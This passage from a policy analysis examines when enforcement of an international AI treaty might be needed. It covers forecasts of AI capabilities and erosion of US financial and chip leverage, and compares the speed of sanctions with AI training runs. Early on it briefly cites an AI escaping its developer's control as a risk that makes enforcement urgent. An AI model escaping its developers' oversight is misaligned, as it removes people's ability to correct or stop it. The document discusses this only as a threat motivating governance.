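Legg has since become more confident, giving a provisional estimate of 65% in November 2026, according to Digg. The survey medians assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' midpoint from 2050 to the later 2050s, but their answers still imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039.

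None of these events marks when enforcement starts to matter. An AI could help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, without doing tax law better than nine in ten professionals at an acceptable price. An agreement also has to work before such a system exists. MIRI's draft would ban training runs of a size that developers have already far exceeded, so in MIRI's view enforcement matters today.

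The need for enforcement continues after the leading developers become able to build such a system. If the computation required falls by two thirds a year, as in the research that Scher and colleagues cite, a violator with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could build one about four years after they could. An agreement that began in 2029 would therefore still need enforcing in the 2030s, against more possible violators.

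### How fast is AI moving?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or by autumn 2028.

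Errors in the measurements would change that date only slightly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler finds that a plausible error in how long the tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation tested. If the measured horizons were 2.3 times too long, the date would be only four months later at the present pace.

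It matters more whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, models would reach a 2,000-hour horizon (a working year) 18 months later, in spring 2030. But Naam finds the gap is growing. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, models wouldn't reach 2,000 hours until about 2038.

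METR's newer tests give the sceptics some support. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

On the other side, AI may be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one leading developer from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these findings.

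Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to plan for earlier dates than the surveys give. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, while AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem in September 2026, found by its AI agents.

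Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Extending that rule to Hassabis's forecast gives a range from 2028 to 2035, though Todd tested it only on short forecasts. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is about whole occupations, so progress on tests may have less bearing on it.

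### How fast could financial leverage erode?

In the earlier example, the United States and its allies control all but 5% of a country's foreign finance. If the share from outside the coalition grows by one percentage point a year, it reaches 15% after ten years. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, the loss of profits from a cut-off falls over that decade from 0.18 to 0.11 log points, or by about 40%, and the loss of national income falls from 3.3% to 2.1%. Nearly two thirds of the decline in leverage comes in the first five years.

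The table varies the speed, starting from 5% at the end of 2026. Each percentage is the modelled loss of profits compared with today's.

| Time for the outside share to grow by ten points | Left after 3 years (2029) | Left after 10 years (2036) | Left after 20 years (2046) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| 10 years | 82% | 60% | 42% |
| 5 years | 71% | 42% | 24% |
| 2½ years | 55% | 24% | 5% |

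Growth of ten percentage points over ten to 20 years seems most likely, but that is a judgement. The dollar's share of reserves has fallen at about that pace since 2001, though China has moved its own trade into renminbi faster since 2022. Neither trend shows how much finance would stay available after an American threat.

The effect also depends on where a country starts. If it already gets 22% of its foreign finance from outside the coalition (the 2019 average), another ten percentage points would reduce the loss by only about a quarter, because the coalition has less leverage over it to begin with.

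A break with the allies would reduce the leverage more than decades of gradual erosion. By the earlier estimates for an average country, about 85% of it would disappear at once if allied banks stopped obeying Washington, even if the dollar's market share stayed the same.

### Could AI make a currency shift faster than any before?

AI could make a flight from the dollar faster than any in history, but moving to another currency would still depend on things AI can't supply quickly. The dollar took about ten years to overtake sterling in reserves, and central banks' flight into gold after 1929 took about three.

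AI could shorten these times by making growth uneven. If AI raised growth to 30% a year in one country while its rival grew at 3%, the first country's economy would double in size relative to the rival's in three years. Foreign firms would have a reason to borrow and trade in the first country's currency long before most forecasters now expect.

Selling could also speed up. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Companies may start letting AI agents manage their cash, and if many use similar models, the agents could react to the same news within seconds. The effect on Washington's leverage would depend largely on what the agents bought. An agent that sold long-term Treasuries and bought three-month ones would stay in dollars and leave that leverage intact.

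AI could write most of the software for a rival payment network in months, but it couldn't get enough other banks to join to make the network useful, or make foreigners trust that they could take their money out of China. China could open its markets by decree without AI, but has chosen not to. The outcome in the table's two-and-a-half-year row is therefore hard to reach through better technology alone, and probably also requires a political break or a financial crisis.

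### What would be left in each period?

The financial ranges below come from the formula and assume that the outside share grows by 10 percentage points in 10 to 20 years and that the allies stay. The compute column is based on Epoch AI's forecasts up to 2030 and on judgement after that.

| When enforcement is needed | Forecasts that point there | Financial leverage compared with today | Compute leverage |
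|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Christiano, Kokotajlo, Hassabis, Patel | 80–90% | Probably strong over new chips, weak over chips already delivered |
| 2030s | Legg's forecast for exceptional abilities | 60–75% in 2036 | Probably weaker against China, still strong against most others |
| After 2040 | Erdil's median, the surveys' medians | 40–60% in 2046 | Anyone's guess |

Neither kind of leverage is likely to disappear before 2030 unless the alliance breaks up or a war stops production in Taiwan. But violators could still use the chips they already have. Epoch's estimates of smuggled chips imply that China had the computing power of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. That would be enough for a very large training run without any more deliveries, if China could gather enough of the chips in a few places.

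In the 2030s, falling costs could weaken enforcement faster than alternatives to the dollar do. If a dangerous model took 10²⁸ operations to train in 2029, training it would cost about $16 billion at the H100 rental price used earlier. If the computation required kept falling by two thirds a year, training the same model would cost about $7 million in 2036. No bank would notice the payments, and a few thousand old chips would be enough. An agreement that successfully banned research into better algorithms would slow this trend, so enforcing that ban early might matter more than preserving financial leverage.

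The effect of erosion also depends on the violator. A financial cut-off already does little to deter a government that thinks AI will decide its future, so erosion changes little there. It matters more in the earlier example of a modest commercial breach. That government expected to gain $8 billion from cheating and lose $15 billion, so the threat deters it until the penalty has shrunk by nearly half. That happens when the outside share reaches about 19%, around 2041 if the share grows by one point a year and around 2034 if it grows by two. For a country with the average outside share of 22%, the penalty is already slightly too small to deter the breach.

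After 2040, Washington might still be able to frighten a violator's suppliers. If dollar business were worth 42% as much to the Istanbul bank, the chance of punishment needed to make it drop its Iranian customer would rise only from 1% to 2.4%. The leverage from compute is harder to judge, because China would have had well over a decade to build its own chipmaking machines, and nobody knows what hardware AI will need by then.

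### From detection to effect

Even if the leverage still exists, it can't prevent a violation that is complete before the violator gives in. Financial pressure has often caused damage within days, but governments have usually taken much longer to change course.

| Target | Pressure | First serious damage | Time until the target changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | United States blocked IMF support for the pound | Days | About a week to a ceasefire, seven weeks to full withdrawal from Egypt |
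| North Korea, 2005 | Action against Banco Delta Asia | Days | First nuclear test after 13 months, then a temporary reactor shutdown after 22, once it had its money back |
| Iran, 2012 | Expulsion from Swift and an oil embargo | Months | About 20 months to an interim nuclear deal |
| ZTE, 2018 | Ban on American parts | Weeks | Under two months to a new settlement |
| Russia, 2022 | Frozen reserves and bank bans | Days | No withdrawal after more than four years |

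The 20 months counted for Iran understate the delay, because the UN had first imposed sanctions more than five years before that period began. Britain gave way quickly because it was defending a fixed exchange rate with small reserves and the pressure came from its main ally. ZTE is the better comparison for an AI developer, because it depended on a steady supply of American parts.

A training run can finish before all but the fastest of these pressures take effect. Suppose a government starts a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, on 100,000 Nvidia chips of average speed for 2026. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips would finish in about two and a half months. If foreign intelligence agencies noticed the run after a month, the other members would have about seven weeks to agree on a response and make it work. If pressure took as long to work as it did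 with Iran, it would come a year and a half too late.

Cutting off a violator's compute would be no quicker than financial sanctions if the violator already owned enough chips to finish its training run. If it rented the chips abroad, their owner could turn them off the same day.

Members might cut the decision from months to days by agreeing on penalties in advance and telling banks what to do on the day of a finding. But a government with savings and food in its shops could hold out just as long. Financial penalties therefore have to achieve most of their effect earlier, by deterring the project or delaying construction of the data centre, which usually takes a year or more.

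Faster AI progress makes late penalties less effective. Patel expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year. If research runs twice as fast as before, a violator gains more than three years of progress at the earlier pace in the 20 months that Iran took.

### Use the leverage now or save it?

Using financial leverage has two opposite effects on later threats. For the Istanbul bank, the force of a threat was *p* × *D*, the chance that Washington carries it out times the profit that depends on dollars. Each use raises *p*, because banks see that Washington carries out its threats, but it also lowers *D* over the following years, as banks and governments find alternatives. A country that never used its leverage would keep most of its customers, but they might eventually stop believing its threats.

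Clayton and colleagues find that when governments defend themselves separately, they fragment the world economy too much, because each ignores the harm its defences do to others. One country's defences can therefore weaken the dollar system more than that country intended.

Restraint in using the leverage matters more the later the leverage will be needed. If heavy use in unrelated disputes made the outside share grow by two percentage points a year instead of one, 71% of today's leverage would remain in 2029 instead of 82%, a loss of about an eighth. In 2036, 42% would remain instead of 60%, a loss of nearly a third. A president who accepts Hassabis's earlier date would therefore lose less by using the leverage now than one who accepts Erdil's later date.

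Restraint is also most valuable before a serious alternative to the dollar exists. Washington loses about a quarter of today's leverage when the outside share grows from 5% to 10%, but only another tenth when it grows from 15% to 20%. The argument for using leverage early is stronger for chips, because Huawei's output could begin to matter around 2030 and every chip sold to a future violator stays useful for years.

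Since nobody knows which forecast is right, it is probably sensible to use secondary sanctions less in minor disputes and to agree on AI penalties early. An agreement signed in the next few years would have most of today's financial leverage behind it. It could also commit the allies before a quarrel over trade or defence leads them to let their banks ignore Washington.
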